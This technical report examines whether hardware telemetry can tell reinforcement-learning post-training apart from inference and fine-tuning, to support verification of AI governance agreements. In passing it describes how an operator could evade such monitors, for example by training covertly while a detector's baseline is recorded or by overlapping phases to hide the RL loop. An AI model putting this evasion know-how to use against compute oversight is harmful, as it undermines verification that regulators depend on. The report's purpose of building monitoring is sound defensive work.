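# Hardware signatures of reinforcement-learning post-training for language models

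## What an RL run does and what a monitor can measure

Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in making a large language model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. In RL post-training, the model generates many answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such cycle because developers train the model further on a fixed set of example texts. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on tasks with checkable answers can improve models beyond what SFT alone achieves, and describes it as a core part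 of reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose a rule restricted RL but allowed inference (running a finished model) and ordinary fine-tuning. An inspector would have to tell the three apart even though they all run on the same GPUs. Because AI companies guard their code, data and weights closely, the inspector would have to rely on telemetry. Telemetry consists of readings of physical activity, such as power draw, chip utilisation, memory use and network traffic, taken without processing the content. Whether it is enough depends on what an RL run physically does and where the inspector can place instruments.

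### Rules that depend on telling workloads apart

Several governance proposals need some version of this check. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want cloud companies to act as intermediaries for regulators and to classify their customers' workloads, largely from data the companies already collect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification. One layer uses sensors outside the chip to confirm that an operator's declared work accounts for all its chip time, for example by matching each workload to an expected physical signature, such as a pattern of power draw. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP)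 and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but let existing models keep running under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four include both off-chip and on-chip checks of chip activity, and the other four include neither. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposals rely on identifying training without saying so.

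The cloud, verification and treaty proposals all mention RL, but none of them proposes distinguishing it from other workloads. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment, and they put RL and fine-tuning together under enhancement. They judge classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pre-training and inference. Baker and colleagues treat RL as a complication for a different check, in which an inspector re-runs parts of a declared training run. One safeguard in that check is to shuffle the training data at random, which is impossible when the model is still generating the data as it trains. Scher and colleagues include RL in their definition of a training run, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, but they put RL on an already trained model under the same post-training limit as fine-tuning.

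A rule that bans only RL is therefore hypothetical, but the draft treaty could accommodate one because it limits runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. If that list included SFT but left out an RL algorithm, inspectors would need to tell the two apart.

Generating answers can take around 70% of the time in an RL run, according to profiles that Sang and colleagues cite. The treaty's definition covers any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", which leaves open whether the operations spent on generation count towards the limit. An operator could try to classify them as inference. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that methods that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations would endanger both the agreement and its verification.

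### Inference and training, phase by phase

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two parts. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token. The software keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them.

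Training works on text that already exists, and it has three phases:

1. In the forward pass, the chip computes how probable the model makes each token of the text, and from this an error measure called the loss.
2. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss through the layers of the model and finds how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The result is the gradient. This phase needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so they have to stay in memory until it is over.
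3. In the optimizer update, the software uses the gradient to change the weights.

SFT repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update over a prepared dataset. The forward pass resembles prefill, since both process many tokens at once without changing the weights. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update, so people who want to detect training look for those two phases.

### One RL step

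In RL, the model being trained is called the policy, and an answer it generates for training is called a rollout. "Rollout" also means the phase in which the policy generates these answers. A rollout can be a single reply or a long sequence of actions with calls to outside tools. The score given to a rollout is called the reward. One RL step runs as follows.

1. Generation. The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RL in the Wild*, a study of RL runs in model production, describe a task with sixteen per prompt. This is ordinary prefill and decode, usually on the same inference software that serves chatbots.
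2. Scoring. For mathematics or code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Where no such rule exists, a trained reward model or a larger "judge" model supplies the score, and that means more inference on a GPU.
3. Log-probability pass. The training software runs a forward pass over the finished rollouts to find how probable the policy makes each token. Many set-ups do the same with a frozen reference model, to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.
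4. Gradient update. Forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update follow, as in SFT. The system typically works through the rollouts in smaller portions, eight of them in one run that Zhou and colleagues profiled.
5. Weight return. The system sends the updated weights to the software that generates rollouts, and the next step begins. Engineers call this weight synchronisation.

In the simplest arrangement each part waits for the one before it. Asynchronous systems let generation continue on slightly older weights while training proceeds.

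The algorithms differ mainly in how they turn rewards into a training signal. A reward means little by itself, because an easy prompt earns high rewards whatever the policy does, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline. What remains is the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the reward and needs training alongside the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. In the formulation that Sang and colleagues give, rollout *i* with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

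Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four rollouts of which one is correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the first more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero. The chips have then done the work of generation and the group contributes nothing to the reward signal.

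Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, they use the log-probabilities from the third part of the step to compute the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. They then multiply the advantage by this ratio. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

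Zhou and colleagues report that a full RL step often takes minutes and can exceed an hour, while a step in other kinds of language-model training takes several seconds and an inference step usually takes less than a second.

### The comparison case

Distinguishing RL from a chatbot service would be a fairly weak test, since any reliable sign of a backward pass would be enough to tell them apart. Distinguishing RL from generate-then-fine-tune is harder. In generate-then-fine-tune, a model generates a dataset once, and the operator may score the answers and discard the bad ones. The operator then runs SFT on the remaining data, using the same model or a different one, and never loads the new weights back into the generator.

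This workload can contain prefill, decode, scoring, forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates in any proportions. An operator could even match the number of tokens generated and trained on in a given RL run. But the workload lacks the fifth part of the RL step, the return of updated weights to the generator, and the repetition that depends on it. So the evidence has to come from the order and recurrence of the phases, or from the movement of weights back to the generator. If an operator loads the fine-tuned model into the generator and produces a second dataset, that counts as returning the weights, and the workload no longer fits the comparison case as defined here.

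Heim and colleagues list one directly relevant observable, the modification of weights in a chip's memory, but rate it as not currently possible to collect. Even if an inspector could collect it, they would still need to know whether the weights also changed on the chips that generate text, because weights change in SFT as well as in RL.

### Where a monitor can measure

Four measuring points recur in the literature.

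| Measuring point | What it records | Usual rate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Power, utilisation and memory use of one GPU | Tens of readings a second | The operator, through the host computer and its software |
| Network counters | Volume of traffic on each link | The polling interval that the operator sets | The data-centre operator or cloud provider |
| Current probe | Supply current of one GPU | Hundreds of thousands of samples a second, or more | The inspector owns the probe; the operator runs the GPU |
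| Facility power meter | Power of a server, a hall or a whole site | Varies with the meter | The utility, the operator or the inspector |

On-chip counters cost least, because data-centre GPUs already have them. Operators read them through NVIDIA's management library, NVML, or through DCGM, which collects readings across many GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) puts the update rate of on-chip telemetry at tens of hertz. Its accuracy is less certain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), NVIDIA's stated accuracy of ±5% applies to power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two old GPU generations, and the documentation gives no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the much later GA100 chip.

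The bigger difficulty is that an inspector who uses these counters has to trust both the chip maker and the operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, but that NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging and exposes them through firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) goes further and assumes that a resourceful operator can modify or virtualise the GPU, and that neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

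Monitoring is easier when the developer rents its hardware from a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer can hardly falsify which hardware it rents or how many hours it uses, since the provider bills for both. The customer can alter its power draw and network traffic, but this would probably make the run substantially less efficient. If the customer rents bare machines and controls all the software on them, the provider has trouble collecting utilisation data but can still measure traffic, because it runs the network. These checks help little when the developer owns the data centre, since the provider and developer are then one company with a reason to collude. For that case, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspection.

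An operator cannot edit the readings from a current probe. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable without touching the conductor, to sample a single H200 GPU 199,808 times a second. But the operator still decides what the GPU runs. Kimpson's monitor learns from recordings of permitted work, so an operator who trains secretly during the recording can leave it unable to detect that training, without setting off an alarm. Scale is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues think that measuring the power of individual chips precisely may require redesigned servers, with a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

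Meters further up the supply are far fewer and easier to guard, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) builds its detector on a passive one. However, their readings also include the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and unrelated jobs. A total over a long period shows the size of a run but not its phases. For example, Ansari cites about 3,600 kWh a day for training the language model BLOOM, which is only an average of 150 kW. Inspectors must also rule out hidden cables and unmetered generators, while the operator worries that a sensor might carry secrets off the site. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice in nuclear inspections, where inspectors read the device logs on site under the owner's supervision. They also suggest that the owner could open up a random sample of the devices.

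Detecting the RL loop depends less on the sampling rates in the table than on the length of the record. A single optimizer update can be brief, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels* looks for its trace in slices of half a millisecond, far too short for an on-chip counter to resolve. But an RL step of five minutes repeats at about 0.003 Hz, which even one reading per second could track. Detectors usually judge one stretch of telemetry, or window, at a time, often between 5 and 300 seconds long. If a step takes ten minutes, a 300-second window covers at most half of it, and that half may be all decode. The step times that Zhou and colleagues report therefore suggest that an inspector looking for the loop would have to link many windows over hours, though this is an inference and not the result of testing a detector on RL.

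## What the algorithm implies for the hardware

RL and fine-tuning both change a model's weights to make certain tokens more probable. They can differ in how strongly each token counts and in where the text comes from. How strongly each token counts makes almost no difference to the hardware. The source of the text matters much more, because in RL the text has to come from a model that is changing.

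### The reward as a multiplier

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, puts SFT, PPO, GRPO and several related methods into one formula. For a prompt q and an answer o with |o| tokens, the gradient is

∇J = E[ (1/|o|) · Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

E is the average over the training examples, and π is the probability the model gives token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient of log π makes that token more probable. The coefficient cₜ sets how far to move, and a negative coefficient reverses the direction.

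The coefficient is one number per token. It is always 1 in SFT and is the advantage in PPO. In GRPO it is the advantage plus a correction if the run uses a reference model. These forms assume one weight update per batch of rollouts. With several updates, the software also multiplies by the probability ratio described earlier, or sets the coefficient to zero where the limit on that ratio applies.

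Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) shows how close SFT and RL are. A model generates several answers to each prompt, and the developer trains on the correct ones. RFT gives each correct answer a coefficient of 1 and each wrong answer 0, whereas in the earlier group of four rollouts, GRPO gave the correct one about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Answers with a coefficient of 0 contribute nothing, so the software can leave them out. For that group, RFT is then SFT on the one correct answer. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) similarly describes SFT as RL on another model's answers with every advantage fixed at 1.

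In each case the chips compute the same log-probability gradients and multiply them by different numbers, which makes the cases hard for a monitor to tell apart. The RL step in the worked example below trains on about two million tokens, so multiplying by the rewards accounts for about two million of the nearly 10¹⁷ operations in the training phase, too few for a power meter to detect.

Measurements in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) fit this. The paper compares GRPO with four variants that change only how rewards become advantages, using a server with eight H200 GPUs. A step took between 63 and 73 seconds, and peak memory differed by less than 3%. Small differences in answer length could account for the spread in time.

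The reward can leave an indirect trace over a whole run because it changes how long the answers get. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on counting problems and repeated the run with different rewards, keeping the prompts, the settings and the number of rollouts (19,200) the same. Rewarding correct answers led to 23.0 million training tokens (about 1,200 per rollout), while a random reward led to 9.3 million (fewer than 500 per rollout). Generation and training would therefore both have taken much longer per step when correct answers were rewarded. The share of groups in which all rollouts earned the same reward also rose, from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. If the software skipped those groups, which have zero advantage, its training phases would get shorter as the run went on. A monitor could in principle detect either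 drift, but its direction depends on the task and the software.

### Why the generator needs the new weights

*DeepSeekMath* also describes an "online" version of RFT. It uses the same coefficients as ordinary RFT and differs only in sampling answers from the current policy instead of the model that training started from. In the paper's experiments, the two performed about equally well early in training, and the online version was clearly better later. Both methods use the same kind of backward pass, so the physical difference is that the online version sends its new weights back to the generator.

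A short proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) helps to explain the result. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let π be the policy in training, and let g be the model that generated the answers. The expected reward of the policy is

J = E_g[ (π/g) · R ]

where E_g is the average over answers from g. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Putting u = π/g gives

J ≥ E_g[ R · log π ] + a constant

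The right-hand side is the SFT objective on the correct answers, so fine-tuning on filtered samples raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, when the policy and the generator give an answer the same probability. The bound loosens as training moves the policy away from the generator. Loading the new weights into the generator brings u back to 1.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Chaudhry compared GRPO, which gave the generator new weights 300 times, with RFT on answers drawn once from the untrained model. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems. Depending on the set of prompts, RFT reached 65.9% to 69.6% and GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8%. Chaudhry then ran RFT in three rounds on one set of prompts, sampling from the latest model each time, and closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead.

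Some of the remaining gap has other causes, because GRPO also learned from wrong answers, used a higher learning rate and, on that set of prompts, generated more rollouts. The 3.2 points are not much larger than the 2.3 points by which a score could change when Chaudhry evaluated the same model on a different machine. All of these results come from one synthetic task. The experiment supports returning the weights but does not show how often an operator has to do it.

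Learning from wrong answers may be easier to give up than sampling from the current policy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, which trains only on answers with a positive reward, matches or outperforms PPO. Chaudhry points out that RAFT draws its answers from the current policy at every iteration. An operator who wanted to disguise RL could therefore use ordinary SFT code for the update, probably with a modest loss in performance, but would still have to keep updating the model that generates the answers.

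### Operations per token

Nearly all the computation in a language model is multiplying large matrices of weights by the numbers that represent tokens. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* derives the number of operations in a forward pass. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. In models that send each token through only part of the network, N counts only the active weights. Attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, adds work that grows with the length of the text. For a model with seven billion weights and answers of 4,000 tokens, it adds about 6%, which the estimates below leave out.

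The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. For each weight matrix, the software computes how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer below, and how the loss depends on the weights. Across all the matrices, each of these two calculations takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. The forward pass takes about another 2N, for a total of about 6N.

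Common resource-saving techniques change this figure. Sang and colleagues saved memory by recomputing intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them, which amounts to a second forward pass and raises the total to about 8N. Chaudhry used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This eliminates almost all the computation of weight gradients, so the total falls to about 4N.

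| Work | Operations per token | When a run needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2N | Always |
| Log-probability pass with the generating policy | 2N | When one batch of rollouts serves several updates |
| Pass through a reference model | 2N | When the objective penalises drift from that model |
| Pass through a reward model | 2 × its own size | When no program can score the answers |
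| Training the policy | 6N | Always |
| Running and training a critic | 8 × its own size | In PPO |

RL trains like SFT except in the middle rows and the last row. A GRPO step with one log-probability pass takes about 10N operations per token. PPO with a critic as large as the policy takes about 18N and must also keep the critic's weights, gradients and optimizer state in memory. The critic should be the easiest of the extras to detect.

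However, an operator can do without most of these extra passes. GRPO has no critic. Jin and colleagues, Chaudhry, and Sang and colleagues all set the penalty for drift to zero, which removes the need for a reference model. If the software makes only one update per batch, the policy in training is still the one that generated the answers, so the probability ratio is 1 and, in principle, needs no separate pass to compute. The extra passes also occur outside RL. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also compares the policy with a reference model. In the form *DeepSeekMath* describes, DPO takes all its answers from the starting model. Finding such a pass would therefore be weak evidence of RL, and failing to find one would be very weak evidence against it.

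### Memory limits decode, computation limits training

Generation accounts for only 2N of the 10N operations, yet it often takes more than half of the time because of memory traffic. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and during decode it fetches all the weights again for every new token.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches. JAX's *All About Rooflines* plots the highest speed a calculation can reach against its intensity. At low intensity, this speed rises in proportion to intensity, because the memory cannot deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Above a critical intensity, it stays constant, because the arithmetic units are the limit.

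NVIDIA lists the H200 at 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in BF16. This format stores each number in two bytes. The 1,979 figure applies only to matrices with a special pattern of zeros. For ordinary matrices, Lenovo Press gives 990 teraFLOPS. Dividing 990 by 4.8 gives a critical intensity of about 206 operations per byte.

The chip performs two operations with each two-byte weight for every token it processes together, or one operation per byte per token. It therefore needs to process about 206 tokens together before computation becomes the limit. Finn calculates 295 for a different accelerator in *How fast can an LLM go?*.

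Training easily passes this threshold, since a single answer of 4,000 tokens is enough, and the prefill of a long prompt passes it too. Decode adds only one token per answer in each pass, so its intensity is about 64 when a chip works on 64 answers. A larger batch would raise the intensity of the work on the weights, but not of the work on the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Each answer has its own cache, and the chip must read every one. Finn concludes that attention during decode remains limited by bandwidth.

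On the same chip, decode keeps the memory busy and leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle, while training is limited by the arithmetic units. This difference is the physical reason to expect the two phases to be distinguishable in telemetry. The same difference exists between a chatbot service and an SFT run.

### A worked example

As an example, a 7B model might generate 512 answers of 4,000 tokens each on eight H200 chips, with each chip holding a full copy of the weights in BF16 (14 GB) and decoding 64 answers. With the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the KV cache would take 57 kilobytes per token. The prompts are assumed to be short enough to ignore.

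In each decode pass, a chip reads 14 GB of weights and about 7.3 GB of caches for 64 answers, which are on average half finished. At 4.8 terabytes per second, these reads take 4.4 milliseconds per pass, or 17.8 seconds over 4,000 passes. The arithmetic alone would take 3.6 seconds, so the chip uses about a fifth of its computing capacity.

The time the other phases take depends on computing speed. The batch contains 2.05 million tokens, and eight chips can perform 7.92 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. One log-probability pass, at 2N operations per token, takes 3.6 seconds, and training, at 6N, takes 10.9 seconds. The whole step takes about 32 seconds.

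Jin and colleagues measured steps of this size when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on eight H200s, using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 512 answers in total. Over steps 11 to 100 of a profiling run, they averaged 0.01367 steps per second, or about 73 seconds per step, which is more than twice the estimate.

Two corrections can close the gap. The first is for answer length, which varies, and the run allowed up to 10,240 tokens. If one answer reaches that limit, its chip needs 10,240 decode passes instead of 4,000, and each pass reads all 14 GB of weights even when only that answer is left. Generation then takes about 36 seconds, although the average length has not changed. The second is for chip speed, because no chip sustains its data-sheet rate. The right-hand column uses 40% of that rate for the two phases limited by computation.

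| Phase | What limits it | Data-sheet minimum | One answer of 10,240 tokens, 40% of peak computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Memory bandwidth | 17.8 s | 36 s |
| Log-probability pass | Computation | 3.6 s | 9 s |
| Training | Computation | 10.9 s | 27 s |
| Total | | 32.3 s | 72 s |

The close match with 73 seconds is partly luck. Jin and colleagues do not report the average length of the answers. If it was 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the same method gives about 40 seconds, and the other 33 would have to come from slower decoding, scoring, the return of the weights and idle time between phases. The estimate has the right order of magnitude and shows how much time a few long answers can add, but it cannot show how the 73 seconds divide between the phases.

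Other runs suggest that the share of time spent on generation varies widely. Sang and colleagues trained two models on 16 H100 GPUs. Generation took 43% of a 291-second step for a 7B model with answers of up to 3,000 tokens, and half of a 628-second step for an 8B model with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 70–80% in typical training tasks. A monitor therefore can't look for one particular ratio of generation to training time.

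The totals don't distinguish reinforcement learning from generate-then-fine-tune either, since generate-then-fine-tune can match them. The main runs in Jin and colleagues' paper have 900 steps, which take about 18 hours at 73 seconds each. Such a run switches from generation to training 900 times, while generate-then-fine-tune switches once.

### Four candidate marks

The algorithm and the usual way of running it suggest four marks that telemetry might reveal:

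1. Alternation: generation and training follow each other many times.
2. Weight return: updated weights move from the training software to the generator many times during the run.
3. Timing dependence: each phase waits for the other, so a delay in generation postpones training, and a delay in training postpones the next round of generation.
4. Batch drain: many answers start together and finish one by one, so the load on the chips falls gradually before training starts.

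Weight return, which generate-then-fine-tune lacks by definition, comes closest to a requirement. The algorithm does not fix how often it must happen, but as the policy moves away from the generator between returns, more of the probability ratios leave the permitted band and more tokens stop contributing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of generation. For the 7B model, returning a full copy of the weights in BF16 means sending 14 GB each time, although an operator may be able to send less.

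RL training also depends to some extent on the timing of generation, because the software cannot train on an answer that does not exist yet. GRPO is stricter, since it needs the rewards of a whole group before it can compute an advantage for any rollout in it. But the group may be only 16 answers, and the formula does not require the system to wait for the other 496 in the batch. If the operator keeps a stock of finished answers, a short delay in generation need not delay training. The stock can't grow without limit, because the answers in it would come from ever older weights. Over a long enough record, generation and training should therefore still keep pace with each other, though this is an inference from the algorithm and not a measured result.

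Every RL run has to generate and train repeatedly, but alternating between the two is an engineering choice. It produces a visible rhythm only if the same chips do both jobs or one pool of chips sits idle while the other works. In the run that Jin and colleagues timed, the cadence would be 0.014 Hz, so a 300-second window would contain about four cycles. If generation and training run continuously on separate chips, both pools may show no break in activity.

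Batch drain is the signature that depends most on developers' habits, although Cheng and colleagues argue that waiting for every answer before the update is necessary for fast and stable training. They note that a typical run with a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 8,000 answers per step. The wait leaves a strong signature. In one of their training traces, about half of all GPU time was spent waiting for the slowest worker. This idle time is expensive, so even developers with nothing to hide have a commercial reason to remove it. Adding chips helps little because each answer must still be generated one token at a time. With twice as many GPUs for generation, training ran only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Cheng and colleagues had more success with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them in parallel. This made generation 2.0 to 2.4 times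 as fast on average without changing the training algorithm. It also raises the arithmetic intensity of decode, and with large batches the checking can reach the chip's computing limit, which would make generation look more like training.

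## How RL systems place generation and training on chips

The operator of an RL run decides which chips generate, which train and whether they wait for one another. These choices largely determine how much of the loop a monitor could see. Generation and training are colocated if they take turns on the same chips, and disaggregated if each has its own pool. A synchronous run completes one phase before starting the next, while an asynchronous run lets the phases overlap.

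Most of the evidence comes from papers and technical reports in which engineers describe their own systems. These sources include timings, memory use and throughput but seldom sensor readings, so most claims about what a monitor would record are inferences from the system's design.

### Taking turns on the same chips

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes an early colocated system whose engine switches a model between training and inference modes. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible system, released as the open-source software verl. In HybridFlow, models that share chips run one after another, because running them together could easily exhaust the memory.

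*Rollplex* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives memory figures for a 32-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The weights, gradients and optimizer state for training take about 68 GiB per chip, and the weights and KV cache for generation take another 44 GiB. Each chip has 80 GB, so the two sets don't fit together, even before training stores any intermediate values.

The switch between phases therefore moves a lot of data. When the last answer is complete, the inference software frees its KV cache, and the training weights, gradients and optimizer state return to the chip from host memory. After the update, they move back to host memory, and the generator loads the new weights into the freed space. In RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for production RL runs, this training state moves as a single block. The optimizer state alone takes 12 bytes per weight, or 360 GB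 for a model with 30 billion weights. For a model of that size, RadixArk measured 24 seconds to move the block off the chips and 8.9 seconds to bring it back. Keeping the optimizer state on disk and fetching it in pieces for the update cut these times to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds.

The earlier estimate for a 7B model on eight H200s gives a rough timeline. In that estimate one answer runs to 10,240 tokens. If every other answer stops at 4,000, and the switch itself takes no time, a step looks like this:

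| Time | Chip with the longest answer | Other seven chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 s | Decode, 64 answers | Decode, 64 answers each |
| 18–36 s | Decode, one answer | Idle |
| 36–45 s | Log-probability pass | Log-probability pass |
| 45–72 s | Forward and backward passes, optimizer update | Forward and backward passes, optimizer update |

With real answer lengths, the chips would empty more gradually. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tracked the KV cache while a 32-billion-parameter model generated 512 answers. Cache use rose until the cache was full, stayed there while waiting prompts could replace finished answers, and then fell. If the inference software reserves the whole cache in advance, a memory counter on the chip would stay flat throughout generation, even as the amount of cache in use changed. Chip utilisation may be more informative, since Lu and colleagues found that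 less than 19% of an H800's processing units were active during decode.

Colocated synchronous RL should be the easiest of the three layouts to recognise, because every chip alternates between decode and training, and all of them switch at about the same time. The movement of training state could be another sign. An RL run could load this state at every step, while generate-then-fine-tune has to load it only once and a chatbot service has none.

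That sign isn't reliable. Fine-tuning software can also keep its optimizer state off the chip to save memory, and an RL run with enough memory can keep everything on the chip. In the 7B example, generation and training together need about 45 GB per chip, excluding intermediate values, if the training state is spread over all eight chips, and an H200 has 141 GB.

Engineers have also shortened the idle period at the end of generation. *APRIL* (2025) uses partial rollouts, in which the system stops waiting once it has enough answers, saves the unfinished ones and continues them in a later batch. The chips still alternate between generation and training, but they spend less time nearly empty, so batch drain is a weaker signature of RL.

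### Two pools that wait for each other

If the operator gives four of the eight chips to generation and four to training, generation takes about 42 seconds by the same method of estimation. This is only slightly longer than before because decoding 128 answers on a chip takes much less than twice as long as decoding 64. The log-probability pass and training together take 72 seconds, twice as long as before. In a synchronous run, the generation pool works for 42 seconds and then waits 72 seconds while the other pool trains, so a step takes about 114 seconds.

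Each chip now alternates between working and sitting idle, since generator chips never run a backward pass and training chips never decode. Finding the loop would require recording both pools, knowing that they belong to the same job, and noticing that one starts when the other stops. A power meter on the whole cluster would probably record a cycle too, because nothing makes the two pools draw equal power, but its data would not be enough to attribute the cycle to RL.

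This layout wastes a lot of chip time. Lu and colleagues compared their system, Rollplex, with both synchronous layouts, on 32 chips each. Rollplex was 1.23 to 1.30 times as fast as the colocated layout and 1.57 to 2.24 times as fast as the disaggregated one. The colocated layout must therefore have been at least 1.2 times as fast as the disaggregated one. The tests used video tasks, so the ratio could differ for text.

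Operators who want separate pools therefore have a reason to overlap the phases. In the simplest version, the generators produce the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this one-step overlap. In the example, a step would again take 72 seconds, with the training pool busy the whole time and the generation pool idle for 30 seconds.

With longer answers, the training pool would wait instead. *ReFlow* (2026) describes how each pool can wait for the other and finds that existing asynchronous systems still keep strict data dependencies between them. A large model that scores the answers may run on a third pool. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* that the load on this pool fluctuates with the generators' output.

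One-step overlap removes most of the idle time from one pool of chips but not from the other. The pools' timing is still linked, because a single slow answer can delay the next update. A monitor with records from both pools could look for these delays, but one that saw only the busier pool would find little to distinguish the run from ordinary inference or fine-tuning.

### Generating without waiting

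Fully asynchronous systems generate answers without waiting for a batch to finish. In AReaL, built by Fu and colleagues, generators start new answers continuously and put finished ones in a store. The training pool updates the policy whenever the store holds enough answers for a batch, which may include answers from several policy versions.

To keep the answers from getting too old, AReaL bounds policy age by restricting how many the generators may start:

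⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

N is the total number of answers, including the one about to start. B is the batch size, i is the current version of the policy and η is the highest permitted policy age. The brackets mean rounding down. If B is 512, the policy is at version 10 and η is 4, the left-hand side can be at most 14, so N can reach 7,680. Training has already used ten batches, or 5,120 answers, which leaves up to 2,560 in progress or in the store. Generators that reach this limit must wait for the next update.

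Setting AReaL's staleness limit, η, to 0 makes it synchronous. A low limit therefore brings back some of the waiting, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also points out, and part of the rhythm that the waiting creates.

A higher limit seems to do little harm. Fu and colleagues used 4 for programming tasks and 8 for mathematics, with a modified form of PPO that tolerates older answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that 4 and 8 worked equally well in another system and adopted 8. An operator who wanted to hide the loop would therefore choose the same limit as one who only wanted to keep the chips busy.

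The generators still have to load new weights from time to time. In a drained update, a generator finishes its current answers before loading the weights. In an in-flight update, it pauses mid-answer, loads the weights and continues, so different parts of one answer can come from different versions of the policy.

*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Laminar both use drained updates, which avoid mixed answers and the need to recompute the KV cache. In Laminar, a process on each generator machine holds the latest weights in main memory, and each generator loads them when it finishes its own batch, so the whole cluster never updates at once.

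A generator working on a few very long answers would have to keep its old weights, so Laminar moves such answers onto fewer generators and frees the others to update. Laminar sets no fixed limit on policy age. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly keeps several versions of the policy running at once.

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, introduced a system with in-flight updates after every optimizer update. AReaL also interrupts its answers, but it discards the KV cache and recomputes it with the new weights. The recomputation is prefill, so it should stand out against decode. The designs imply these patterns on a generator chip:

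| Update | Example | Likely pattern on a generator chip |
|---|---|---|
| Drained | Laminar | Load falls as answers finish, the chip loads new weights, and load rises again |
| In flight, cache recomputed | AReaL | Decode stops, the chip loads new weights, and a burst of prefill comes before decode resumes |
| In flight, cache kept | PipelineRL | Steady decode with a brief pause |

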